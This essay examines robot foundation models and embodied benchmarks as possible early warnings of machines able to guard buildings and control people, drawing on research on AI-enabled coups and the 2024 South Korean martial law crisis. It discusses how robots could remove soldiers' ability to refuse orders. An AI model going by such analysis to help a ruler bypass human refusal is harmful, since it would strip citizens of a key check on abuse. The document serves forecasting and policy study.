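# Robot foundation models and robotics benchmarks as early signs of machine guarding and policing ability

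## Why machine guarding ability matters and what could forecast it

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that engineers train on broad data (text, pictures, video, recordings of robots at work) and then adapt to control robots on many tasks. For decades, a robot program did one job, such as welding a seam or climbing a stair. The newer models take an instruction in ordinary language, such as "take out the trash", and turn it into movement, sometimes in rooms that aren't in their training data. Researchers track their progress with embodied benchmarks, which are standard sets of simulated or physical tasks for scoring the systems that control robots.

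Many of those tasks come from kitchens and workshops, but a machine that can find its way through a building, open the doors and keep track of the people inside has some of the abilities a guard needs. The scores might therefore give early warning of machines that can guard buildings, patrol streets and control people, though the benchmarks were not designed for that purpose. Whether the scores do give such warning is an open question, and it matters because of who does that work now.

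### The people who can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse an order that looks illegal or wrong. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this dependence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. If robots that obey one person replace the soldiers, they argue, the ruler no longer risks soldiers refusing orders. Resisting afterwards also gets harder, because strikes lose their force when machines can do the strikers' work.

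In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to argue that soldiers want above all to avoid shooting at one another, and so side with whoever they expect to win. A plotter therefore has to create that expectation, for instance by taking the radio station and announcing a victory that nobody contradicts. On this account, machine soldiers would matter long before they made up a whole army. Davidson thinks a tenth of the force would be enough if it were loyal to the plotter and the other nine tenths did nothing during the crisis.

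South Korea provides a recent example of the human check. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which has the power to demand an end to martial law. According to the Constitutional Court ruling translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), he ordered the army's special forces to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside". The Assembly still voted, about two and a half hours after the declaration. The court put this down to public resistance and to the "passive execution of duties by the military and police".

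*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names some of the people that phrase refers to. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring the lawmakers out, but he told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. The army's helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to fly over Seoul. He refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for, which delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. Legal officers at two commands objected that their orders were unlawful, and one army corps stayed in barracks as a result. The soldiers who did reach the Assembly tried to avoid violence and fired no shots at citizens.

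Robots at the Assembly's doors would have replaced the soldiers who held back and the field officers who told them to do so, but not the lawyers or the colonel who controlled the airspace. A ruler would need software or more compliant staff to replace people in those desk jobs.

Human refusal, the check that robots might remove, is also unreliable, though it was enough that night. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, did not act on an order to arrest lawmakers, but he did send the police who sealed off the building, and other army corps sent their troops. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that a court later sentenced Cho to 12 years in prison. The same court sentenced Yoon to life in February 2026, and both sides appealed.

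Davidson and his co-authors attach a large condition to their argument. For AI to raise the risk of coups notably, they write, it needs "capabilities far beyond those we see today", and they wrote that in April 2025. They have in mind systems that surpass top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can also control robots good enough to replace a soldier fully. They expect pressure to build military machines that follow the law and not just the leader, so the ability to replace soldiers is only half of the danger. The other half is whose orders the machines take. (They would also extend the safeguards for military robots to general-purpose ones that somebody could quickly convert.)

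Guarding a door requires much less ability than outwitting a military's general staff, and human night guards do it without surpassing top experts at anything. Machines could therefore gain the physical ability to guard before or after they become superhuman planners, so a forecast of one is a poor forecast of the other.

### What guarding and patrolling consist of

Enforcement capability is the ability of machines to keep people out of a place, inside it or moving through it without willing human enforcers. Willingness matters because human enforcers can refuse. If a patrol robot calls an officer whenever it meets trouble, the officer can decline to step in, and a person controlling a robot from a distance (teleoperation) can stop. In both cases the ruler still needs people to cooperate, though perhaps fewer than before, and a smaller group is easier to select for loyalty.

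The parts of a guard's job vary greatly in difficulty. To keep to a route, the robot must know where it is, get over kerbs and round parked bicycles, and return to its charger. It must also notice people and anomalies, which means telling a cleaner with a key from a burglar, or spotting an open window that should be shut. These two tasks take up most of an uneventful night.

Contact with people is harder. The machine has to approach and follow a person who may run, hide in a crowd or double back, without knocking over anybody else. Then it has to get people to obey what it says, which is harder than producing the words. People obey a guard largely because of what they expect to happen if they don't. Singh makes the same point about soldiers on a larger scale. People will therefore give little weight to orders from a robot they know to be harmless.

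Handling doors and barriers requires hands, or something like them. In Seoul, police closed off the Assembly, lawmakers climbed over walls to get in, and soldiers broke windows. A machine guard would have to open, shut and lock doors, drag fences into place, and respond when somebody climbs over. Physically stopping people is harder still, because they resist and are easily injured. A cruder approach is to block the doorway with a heavy enough machine, or to use an armed one that can threaten people without touching them. The robot also has to keep working for hours in rain and darkness, while people throw paint at its cameras or try to tip it over.

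Some enforcement work, such as finding people, falls outside robotics and relies mostly on phone records and cameras. South Korea's defence minister also wanted the locations of 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders, so that they could be arrested.

A robot can score well on each part of guarding and still be a bad guard. Suppose an incident calls for all seven parts, and the robot manages each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets through the whole incident with probability $0.9^7$, or about 48%. The probability is lower against a determined intruder, who will target the robot's weakest part, and how weak that part is is hard to infer from the average score.

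Time has a similar effect. If a robot has a 1% chance each hour of getting stuck so badly that a human has to rescue it, the chance of at least one rescue in a 12-hour shift is about 11%. That may be tolerable for one robot, but a force of a thousand would need about ten rescues an hour. Each rescue requires a mechanic or an operator to go out into the street, and those people can also refuse.

It would be a mistake to wait for a machine that does everything, because enforcement capability comes in degrees, and as it rises a ruler has to find fewer willing people. If robots patrol the routes and watch the fences, a small loyal squad can cover ground that used to take a large and less reliable one. The police robots now in service, such as those on traffic duty in Hangzhou in eastern China, work alongside officers in roughly this way.

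### How a vision-language-action model works

The robot models most relevant to handling doors, barriers and other objects are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction, and outputs robot movements. A good example is π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence published in April 2026. The paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's construction in detail.

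They started with Gemma3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It had never controlled a robot, but it had already learned from large collections of pictures and text to connect images with words. This helps the robot understand an instruction like "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". It also reduces the need for recordings of robots, which Lin, Arora and colleagues point out in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* are orders of magnitude scarcer than the pictures and text on the internet.

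The demonstrations come next. In each one, a person teleoperates a robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and the person's commands. Annotators then describe each segment in words. Ai and colleagues also added failed attempts, autonomous runs by earlier models, videos of people doing chores, and ordinary images and text from the web.

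Training then amounts to imitation. In symbols, the engineers look for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, C_t)\right]$$

Here $a_{t:t+H}$ is the next short run of movement commands in a recording, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot has recently sensed, and $C_t$ is the prompt, which holds the instruction. Training adjusts the model to assign high probability to the movements that followed in the recordings, though the method in π0.7 raises an approximation to this quantity. The trained model, $\pi_\theta$, is a policy, a program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement.

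A language model outputs tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list, but motors need smooth streams of numbers. One solution is to compress movements into special action tokens, which the model predicts just as it predicts words. Another is to add a separate module that produces the numbers directly. π0.7 does both. During training, its vision-language part learns to predict action tokens, while an "action expert" with 860 million parameters takes that part's internal activity as input and learns to produce the actual motor commands. The builders block the expert's training signal from flowing back into the vision-language part, which therefore learns only from the more stable task of predicting tokens.

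The action expert uses a method called flow matching, which Lin and colleagues also use and write out compactly. Take a real run of movements $A$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, and blend them:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

During training, the module receives the blend and learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, there is no recording, so the module starts from pure noise and takes a few steps in the directions it predicts. In π0.7, it takes five steps to produce 50 commands, which make up one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a new batch, so it revises its plan two or three times a second.

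Ai and colleagues also include an unusual amount of information in the prompt. They label recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and when the robot is working they ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. To test whether the labels helped, they trained models on four portions of their laundry recordings, ranging from the best 30% to all of them. With labels, the model kept improving even as they added poorer recordings, whereas without labels these could make it worse. Mediocre recordings are much easier to get than excellent ones, so this result is one reason to expect progress to continue.

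The resulting models are good at chores. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. The second figure measures transfer, which means performing a skill with objects, places or people absent from the training data. In one trial, the model folded shirts with a large industrial pair of arms for which it had no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators trying the task on those arms for the first time.

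The robot did less well on longer unfamiliar jobs. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single command, so a person had to talk it through the steps. The team could then train another model on that coaching to give the instructions instead of the person.

The task in the tests most relevant to guarding is probably one in which the robot drives through a door. The other tasks involve coffee, cardboard boxes, vegetables and laundry, and nothing in them resists the robot. A policy that imitates recordings will need either recordings of people who resist or a great deal of transfer from tasks without resistance, and success rates drop when a policy has to transfer. A police force would not have to build such a model from scratch, though. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has offered a trial version of its latest models over the internet, and customers can upload their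 own recordings and adapt the models to their own robots. The models run on remote servers, so the company can presumably cut a customer off, which would make its staff another group of people who could refuse to cooperate.

Lin and colleagues, most of them at the Toyota Research Institute, trained 89 policies on different mixtures of data and ran them 58,000 times in simulation and 2,835 times on physical robots. Adding action tokens brought no statistically significant benefit, though their set-up differs from that of π0.7, so this does not settle whether the tokens help there. Adding picture-and-text data, or recordings from other kinds of robot, clearly improved performance on unseen tasks and in changed lighting and surroundings, but made no significant difference on familiar tasks. A benchmark built only from familiar tasks would therefore not have shown the improvement in the ability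 that matters for a new building or a new street.

### Four tests of an early warning

A leading indicator is a measurement that reliably changes before the thing people want to forecast does. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, uses the term for light, quick tests during training that show when a model has improved sharply and deserves a closer look. The report covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking and autonomous AI, not robots, but much of its reasoning applies to them too, as does its warning that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world ability.

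An invented example illustrates the requirements. Ten robot makers enter a benchmark in which a robot has to open, pass through and shut twenty kinds of door. Once a year, each maker's robot also has to guard a museum entrance for a night, without human help, while actors try to get in. Over five years, the median door scores are 20%, 50%, 85%, 97% and 98%. No robot keeps the actors out until the fifth year, when three do.

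The benchmark partly shares skills with the target, since a guard needs to handle doors, but the door test involves no actors. Results on both went up, but so does nearly everything in robotics, so this is weak evidence that one predicts the other. Better evidence would be that, among robots of the same year, the ones that do better with doors also do better at the museum. The Frontier Model Forum likewise looks for tests that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, but notes that most benchmarks connect only indirectly to real risks.

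To give warning, the measurement also has to rise before the ability does. Here the door scores take off in the second and third years, and the entrance holds in the fifth. Those two years would be a useful warning if a parliament needs one year to pass a law, but not if it needs four.

A useful benchmark must leave room for scores to rise, and the door test no longer does. Its scores rose by only one point between the fourth and fifth years, when robots became able to hold the entrance. The usual remedy is a harder test, but it can be too hard. A test on which every robot scores zero for years is as uninformative as one on which they all score 98%.

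That leaves false alarms and misses. Suppose a door score of 80% sets off the alarm. Eight of the ten makers pass that mark in the third year, and the other two never do. Three robots later hold the entrance, and two of them come from those eight makers. The third comes from a maker that failed the door test completely. Its half-tonne robot uses a cruder method, parking across the doorway. So the alarm gave two correct warnings and six false ones, and it missed one robot.

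Whether that record is acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. If $p$ is the share of alarms that turn out to be right, $M$ the cost of ignoring a real one and $F$ the cost of a wasted follow-up, then following up pays when

$$pM > (1-p)F$$

With $p$ at one quarter, $M$ has to be more than three times $F$. This condition is easy to meet when the follow-up is only a closer test, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts on similar grounds that developers may test too many models rather than too few. The condition is harder to meet when the follow-up is a ban on robots in the street. People may also ignore a seventh alarm after six false ones.

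Machines have not yet held a real place against people without willing humans backing them, so nobody can check how well any benchmark predicts enforcement capability itself. Researchers can check predictions of narrower events, such as whether a control policy that scores well in simulation also works on the physical robot, or whether a strong laboratory result comes before a paid patrol.

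## LIBERO, RoboArena and RoboLab: tests of handling objects, simulated and real

Researchers run most tests of object handling in simulation, because a computer can reset the scene instantly and repeat a task thousands of times. In a real kitchen, a person has to put things back after a robot fails. Simulated results are useful as a warning only if they also hold for physical robots, and several teams have now measured how far they do.

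### LIBERO and its harder variants

*LIBERO* (2023) introduced a popular simulated test for studying lifelong learning, a robot's ability to use what it already knows to learn new tasks. Researchers now also use the test to compare VLAs. A simulated arm faces a table or kitchen counter and gets a written instruction. Examples in *Libra-VLA* (2026) include putting a wine bottle on a rack and moving a black bowl from beside a cookie box to a plate.

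The usual version of LIBERO has 40 tasks in four groups of ten, and *SemanticVLA* (2025) describes what varies within each group. LIBERO-Spatial changes how the objects are arranged but keeps the objects the same. LIBERO-Object changes which objects the robot has to pick out but keeps the positions the same. LIBERO-Goal changes what the robot must do with the same objects and layout. LIBERO-Long combines all these changes in longer tasks, such as putting two mugs on two different plates. An attempt succeeds only if the robot reaches the whole goal. In *GIFT* (2026), for example, the robot gets 50 attempts at each task, or 2,000 in all, and its score is the share that succeed.

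Those scores are already close to 100%. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies, and the best reached 97.6%. With 2,000 attempts, chance alone gives that score a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way, so the test can't separate that policy from others in the study that scored 97.5% and 97.1%. By May 2026, *See What Matters* was describing results on the original LIBERO as "highly saturated".

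Fei and colleagues then changed the simulated scenes in seven ways. They moved the camera, started the arm in a different pose, added or shifted objects, reworded the instructions, and altered the lighting, the backgrounds and the noise in the pictures. Success rates for three of the policies show how uneven the damage was:

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Objects added or shifted | Instruction reworded |
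|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four groups | 97.6% | 57.9% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 71.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% |

Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm, because the robots had learned which movement goes with which scene and hardly needed the words. Fei and colleagues suspected this and ran the robots with no instruction at all. On the LIBERO-Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before. When the researchers replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the soup anyway. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which introduced another set of altered tasks, similarly attributes most scores above 90% to "rote memorization". Its standard test, as *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes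 it, changes the objects, their positions, the wording or the task itself, and scores each kind of change separately over 200 attempts per group.

An intruder could easily defeat a robot guard that had memorized one lobby by moving the furniture. But this weakness has shrunk quickly. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), published seven months after LIBERO-Plus, a new policy succeeded 69.7% of the time with the camera moved and 66.0% with a different starting pose, partly because it describes movements relative to what the robot sees rather than to a fixed point in the room.

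The size of the disturbance also matters. *LIBERO-MOR* (November 2026) applies each disturbance at three strengths. The success rate of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the camera moved further, and from 59.5% to 16.5% as errors grew in the robot's reading of its own hand position. Typing errors in the instruction also lowered performance at full strength, while changes in brightness had little effect. For guarding, the worst result again matters more than the average.

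### BEHAVIOR: long household jobs

LIBERO's arm stays at a table, but the simulated robot in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition run from Stanford, moves through whole houses. It has wheels, a bending torso and two arms. The 2026 edition had 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Human operators controlling the robot took just under six minutes per task on average, and each policy had one and a half times the average human time for the task.

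The competition ranks entries by Q-score, which Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the share of a task's sub-goals that the robot has met. A robot that meets three of four sub-goals scores 0.75, but the full success rate counts only completed tasks.

He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that their entry, which came second in 2026, had a Q-score of 0.615 and completed 41.2% of its attempts. The 2025 winner had a Q-score of 0.260. That is a very large rise for one year, although the organisers had changed the competition by doubling the number of tasks, adding houses, and cutting the time limit, which had been twice the human average.

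Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, help separate the effect of better robots from the effect of different tasks. They won in 2025 and entered again a year later with an improved version of the same model. Its Q-score on the 50 old tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, despite a tighter time limit. It scored 0.392 across all 100 tasks, which implies about 0.41 on the new ones. This result placed ninth, though it would have won easily a year earlier. The new tasks were therefore only slightly easier, at least for this policy, and most of the jump between the two years' top entries probably reflects better robot control.

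Some of the progress came from general-purpose language models, which Anthropic has also tried on LIBERO tasks. Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 tasks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which moved the robot through a set of software tools. Its mean Q-score was 0.639, against 0.108 for their trained policy. They had picked those tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the gap overstates its general advantage. They also cite another system that used Astra to attempt all 100 tasks once each and completed 37%. Preparation and execution together took more than 400 minutes per task on average. The simulated clock stops while the model computes, so the long run time costs money but doesn't lower the score. A robot guarding a doorway would have to respond in real time.

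BEHAVIOR is more useful than LIBERO as an early warning because its scores still have room to rise, while LIBERO's no longer do. At the current pace, BEHAVIOR scores may soon run out of room too.

### RoboArena: paired trials on real robots

Tests on real robots take a lot of work, partly because every laboratory has to copy the same scene, down to the lighting and camera angles. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) dropped this requirement. Seven universities used the same type of robot, a single arm with a gripper, mounted on a movable table, but their evaluators could choose any scene and any task.

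In each trial, the evaluator requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random and doesn't reveal which they are. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction and runs one policy, then puts everything back and runs the other. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and says which was better and why. Conditions have to match only within the pair, so it doesn't matter if one laboratory is brighter than another.

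The next step is to turn hundreds of such preferences into one ranking. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, do this by giving each policy a number $R$ such that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If two policies have equal ratings, each should win half the time. If $A$ leads by 200 points, it should win about 76% of the time. After each trial, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move when the result was less expected. If at most 32 points can move, the favourite in this example gains about 8 for winning, while the underdog gains about 24 for an upset. The closely related Bradley-Terry method fits all the ratings at once, choosing those that make the recorded results most likely.

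Both methods treat every trial as if conditions were the same. But a preference is weak evidence of which policy is better when the task is so hard that both fail. Atreya and colleagues therefore added numbers for how hard each kind of task is and how well each policy performs on it. The method estimates these numbers from the preferences alone.

To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the five remaining policies on the same task after each of 612 paired trials. The average progress across all 4,284 runs gave a reference ranking. Rankings from the paired trials came closer to it than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy, and the version that allowed for task difficulty came closest. About 100 paired trials were enough for a good ranking.

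An Elo rating only describes how a policy compares with its rivals. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, and if every robot in the pool became twice as reliable, the ratings might barely move. The evaluators can also choose harder tasks as the robots improve, which keeps the test from becoming too easy, as LIBERO did, but leaves it without a fixed pass mark. RoboArena can therefore identify the best policy, but a government that wants to know when robots can reliably shut a door would have to look at the progress scores and the videos.

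### RoboLab: real training, simulated testing

Policies do well on LIBERO partly because they train in simulated scenes almost identical to those in the test. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing policies that learned to control the robot only from real-world recordings. The recordings come from DROID, a large collection made with the same type of arm that RoboArena uses. The simulated test has 120 tabletop tasks, such as putting a red bowl in a grey bin or sorting fruit, and each policy attempts every task ten times.

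The best policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded only 28.0% of the time. It was followed by the same company's π0-FAST (15.5%), GR00T N1.6 (7.2%), π0 (5.0%) and a simpler policy built on the vision-language model PaliGemma (3.4%). In the tests by Fei and colleagues, a version of π0 trained on LIBERO scored 94.2% on that benchmark. Vague instructions cut π0.5's score to 15.3%. On the most complex tasks, π0.5 finished only 13.5% of attempts but earned 44% of the partial credit, so it often began correctly and then failed near the end.

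These scores no longer reflect what robots can do in the simulator. AMP1, a system built around a language-model agent, succeeds 86.0% of the time on NVIDIA's current leaderboard for the test. The runner-up, also a language-model agent, succeeds 57.1% of the time, and the best VLA 49.2%. π0.5 remains at 28.0%. A forecast of how far off capable robots were, based on the April paper, would have been badly wrong by the end of the year.

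### Measuring agreement between simulation and reality

RoboLab's developers say that it ranks policies as real tests do. Three common measures of sim-to-real agreement can help to judge such a statement. Let $x_i$ be policy $i$'s success rate in simulation and $y_i$ its success rate on physical robots, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

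It equals 1 when the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation with each score replaced by its rank. It equals 1 whenever the two rankings match, however uneven the gaps between scores.

Neither measure distinguishes between swapping two policies that are almost equally good and swapping two that are far apart in reality but close in simulation. Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, does. For each of the $N$ policies it finds the worst mistake in ordering that involves that policy, measured by the real difference in performance, and then averages these:

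$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |y_i - y_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(x_i < x_j) \neq (y_i < y_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if simulation puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise, so lower values are better.

Suppose four policies succeed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time on physical robots, and researchers use two simulators to predict these rates. The first simulator gives half the real success rate for every policy. The second gives the exact rates for the two weakest policies but swaps the rates of the two strongest.

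| | A | B | C | D | Pearson | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robots | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | | | |
| Halving simulator | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Swapping simulator | 20% | 40% | 65% | 60% | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The swapping simulator puts only C and D in the wrong order, and in reality they differ by 20 points. The worst violation is therefore 0.20 for each of them and zero for the others, which averages to 0.10.

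The halving simulator scores perfectly on all three measures, but its success rates are off by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the swapping simulator. If a safety agency wanted an alarm when any robot passed 50%, the swapping simulator would trigger it for both C and D, but the halving simulator would trigger it for neither. A company choosing which robot to buy needs the correct ranking. An early warning also requires accurate success rates, or at least a known way to convert simulated rates into real ones.

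Yang and colleagues report that RoboLab's results have a rank correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with RoboArena's. They reasonably put more weight on the rank correlation, since success rates and Elo ratings need not be linearly related. But only four policies had results in both tests. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a simulator with no connection to reality would match RoboArena's ranking exactly about 4% of the time. The four policies are also closely related. π0.5, π0-FAST and π0 come from one company, and the fourth is based on PaliGemma, which π0 also builds on.

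The published comparison therefore supports RoboLab's ranking within one family of VLAs. It doesn't cover the language-model agents that now lead the table, which work quite differently. It also can't confirm that π0.5 would succeed 28% of the time on real versions of these tasks, because an Elo rating doesn't include a success rate.

### Direct comparisons in REALM and RoboDojo

A better check of the level is to build the same scene twice, once in a laboratory and once in software. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) did this with a DROID robot in *REALM*. To make the simulated arm move like the real one, they first replayed three recorded movements in the simulator and adjusted 14 numbers describing the joints' friction and inertia until the simulated arm followed nearly the same path. They then ran three VLAs on seven tasks, under five kinds of change such as a moved camera or a heavier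 object, in nearly 800 matched pairs of real and simulated runs.

REALM scores progress through the stages of a task, not just final success. For opening a drawer, the robot earns credit for reaching it, for touching and moving it, and for having it 50%, 75% and 95% open. Progress in simulation correlated strongly with progress on the real robot, both overall and under each kind of change, and MMRV, a measure of ranking errors, was low. The scores were also nearly equal in simulation and on the real robot, so REALM's simulator, unlike the halving simulator, gives roughly the right scores, at least in this laboratory. The test of ranking is weaker, since three models allow only six possible orders. Much of the correlation may come from some tasks being harder than others both in simulation and on the real robot.

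This agreement between simulated and real results required careful tuning and covers only one type of arm on short tasks. Where a simulator is less exact, a few physical runs can help correct it. Sedlacek and colleagues mention SureSim, a method that combines a few real trials with many simulated ones.

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found looser agreement on a larger scale. They tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks and ten of those policies on 18 physical tasks, with three types of two-armed robot. As of July 2026, the best policy in simulation succeeded 8.8% of the time, and the best on physical robots, π0.5, succeeded 12.8% of the time. Skilled human operators controlling the same arms succeeded 76% of the time in simulation and 100% on physical robots, so the tasks were possible and the failures came from the policies.

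π0.5 also led the ten policies in simulation. Further down, the order changed a lot. InternVLA-A1 was eighth of the ten in simulation and second on physical robots. If one ranks all ten by their published partial-credit scores, the rank correlation comes to about 0.58, well short of RoboLab's perfect match. Some of that gap has nothing to do with the quality of the simulator, because Chen and colleagues deliberately used different tasks in the two settings. This is closer to the situation of somebody trying to forecast guarding ability, though. The simulated test will never contain exactly the building, the robot and the people that matter.

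Physical trials also exposed faults that a score doesn't show. One policy, DM0, sent such unstable commands that people had to watch the robot closely or step in. The same fault, which only lowers the score in simulation, could injure somebody on a patrol.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, now ranks above all 40 public policies in a comparison on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, although it still has difficulty with precise and fast movements. The same paper describes a new policy that succeeds 94% of the time on a simulated two-arm benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, and 58% of the time on 12 real tabletop tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the 36-point gap may reflect harder tasks rather than the move from simulation to physical robots. π0.5 succeeded 27% of the time on the same real tasks, so performance on physical robots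 is improving too.

### Video models as simulators

The simulators described so far calculate physics from rules, and somebody has to specify each object's shape, weight and friction. A learned video model, or world model, learns from examples instead, so nobody has to build the scene. It takes the current camera picture and a proposed series of movements, and generates the video that should follow. To test a policy inside it, researchers show the policy the generated picture, feed its next movements back into the video model, and repeat.

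Sedlacek and colleagues note that researchers have successfully trained such models on varied robot recordings, including DROID. In describing WorldArena, a benchmark for these models, He and colleagues mention that they can be used to test policies, generate training data and plan movements. Some policies also predict video themselves. He and colleagues' BEHAVIOR entry, built on a model called Cosmos 3, is a "world action model", which predicts upcoming images and movements together. They cite experiments with a similar model, Fast-WAM, in which removing video prediction from training hurt performance more than skipping it while the robot was working. Learning to predict video therefore seems to improve control even if the robot makes no such predictions while it works.

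Video models have serious drawbacks as test grounds. In a physics simulator, an engineer can make a box exactly twice as heavy and see what changes. Sedlacek and colleagues point out that video models don't offer such fine control, and nothing guarantees that their worlds obey physics. Each generated picture feeds into the next, so a small error can grow during a long task until, for example, a cup melts into the table and the rest of the test is meaningless.

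For guarding, video models have one advantage over physics simulators, which contain no people unless somebody programs their behavior. A video model trained on enough footage could in principle show a person ducking under the robot's arm, but a real person might act differently, and footage of people resisting robots is presumably scarce.

### How much of a guard's work these tests cover

Opening and closing things is the part of guarding that these tests cover best. REALM has two cabinet drawers. BEHAVIOR's robot moves between rooms and opens fridges, and He and colleagues trained separate add-ons to their policy for opening and for closing. One of RoboDojo's physical tasks is putting something away in a safe, which the best policies completed in two of ten attempts. A simulated task is inserting a key. Chen and colleagues watched many policies fail to line up the key and then push anyway,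 an error that would lead a robot guard to leave a door unlocked without detecting the failure.

LIBERO, RoboArena and RoboLab mainly test general object handling, which resembles the warehouse picking that some robots already do commercially. This skill matters less for guarding than for housework, though a guard may have to pick up a bag or clear a doorway. The tests rarely involve barriers, and an arm on a table can't drag a fence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RoboLab contains few tasks that depend on precise force, which a robot would need to hold a door against somebody pushing it.

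The robots are also slow. In REALM, the two π models took about 20 seconds on average to do simple jobs with a single object or drawer. AMP1, the leader on RoboLab, moves its gripper at an average of 8 centimetres a second. An intruder walking at a normal pace would cover well over a metre a second, which is more than 12 times as fast.

The largest omission, as in the tests of π0.7, is a person who resists the robot. A few tasks involve movement, such as RoboDojo's conveyor belt, but nothing in these tests hides from the robot, grabs its arm or learns from its mistakes.

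Researchers could adapt RoboArena's method to measure how robots cope with resistance. An evaluator might tell two policies in turn to keep a door shut while a volunteer tries to get through. Elo ratings were designed for opponents, so robots and volunteers could share one scale. At present, a trained evaluator tries out each new policy, ready to stop it before it damages the robot. The safety rules would first have to change to protect the volunteer as well.

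## Tests of moving among people and following them

Several benchmarks test robots around people, unlike the object-handling tests. In some, the robot follows written directions through an occupied building. In others, it has to cross a busy room without hitting anybody, or keep one person in view. Researchers built these tests mostly for service and companion robots, so polite behavior scores higher. A guard robot should also be polite to most people, but it sometimes has to stay put when somebody wants it to move.

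### Written directions through occupied buildings

*HA-VLN 2.0* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simulated robot directions that mention people. In one example, the robot must leave a library, pass someone searching a bedroom for a lost item, and stop outside a closet. The directions average 112 words. The robot sees through its cameras and moves in steps, typically 25 centimetres forward or a 15-degree turn.

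The test places 910 simulated people in scans of 90 real buildings, where they pace with a phone, chat in groups or climb stairs. Each person repeats a fixed animation of 120 frames, whatever the robot does. Of those who walk about, roughly 60% cover a metre or less, and under 4% cover more than two metres.

A run succeeds only if the robot stops within three metres of its goal and avoids colliding with people on the way. The benchmark also has a separate collision rate:

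$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{\beta L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\min\big(c_i - |A_i|,\; 1\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of runs, $c_i$ is the number of collisions with people in run $i$, $|A_i|$ is the number of close encounters that even the reference route involves, and $\beta$ is the share of instructions in which people affect the route. Each run adds at most 1, so a robot that hits people five times in a run scores no worse than one that hits somebody once.

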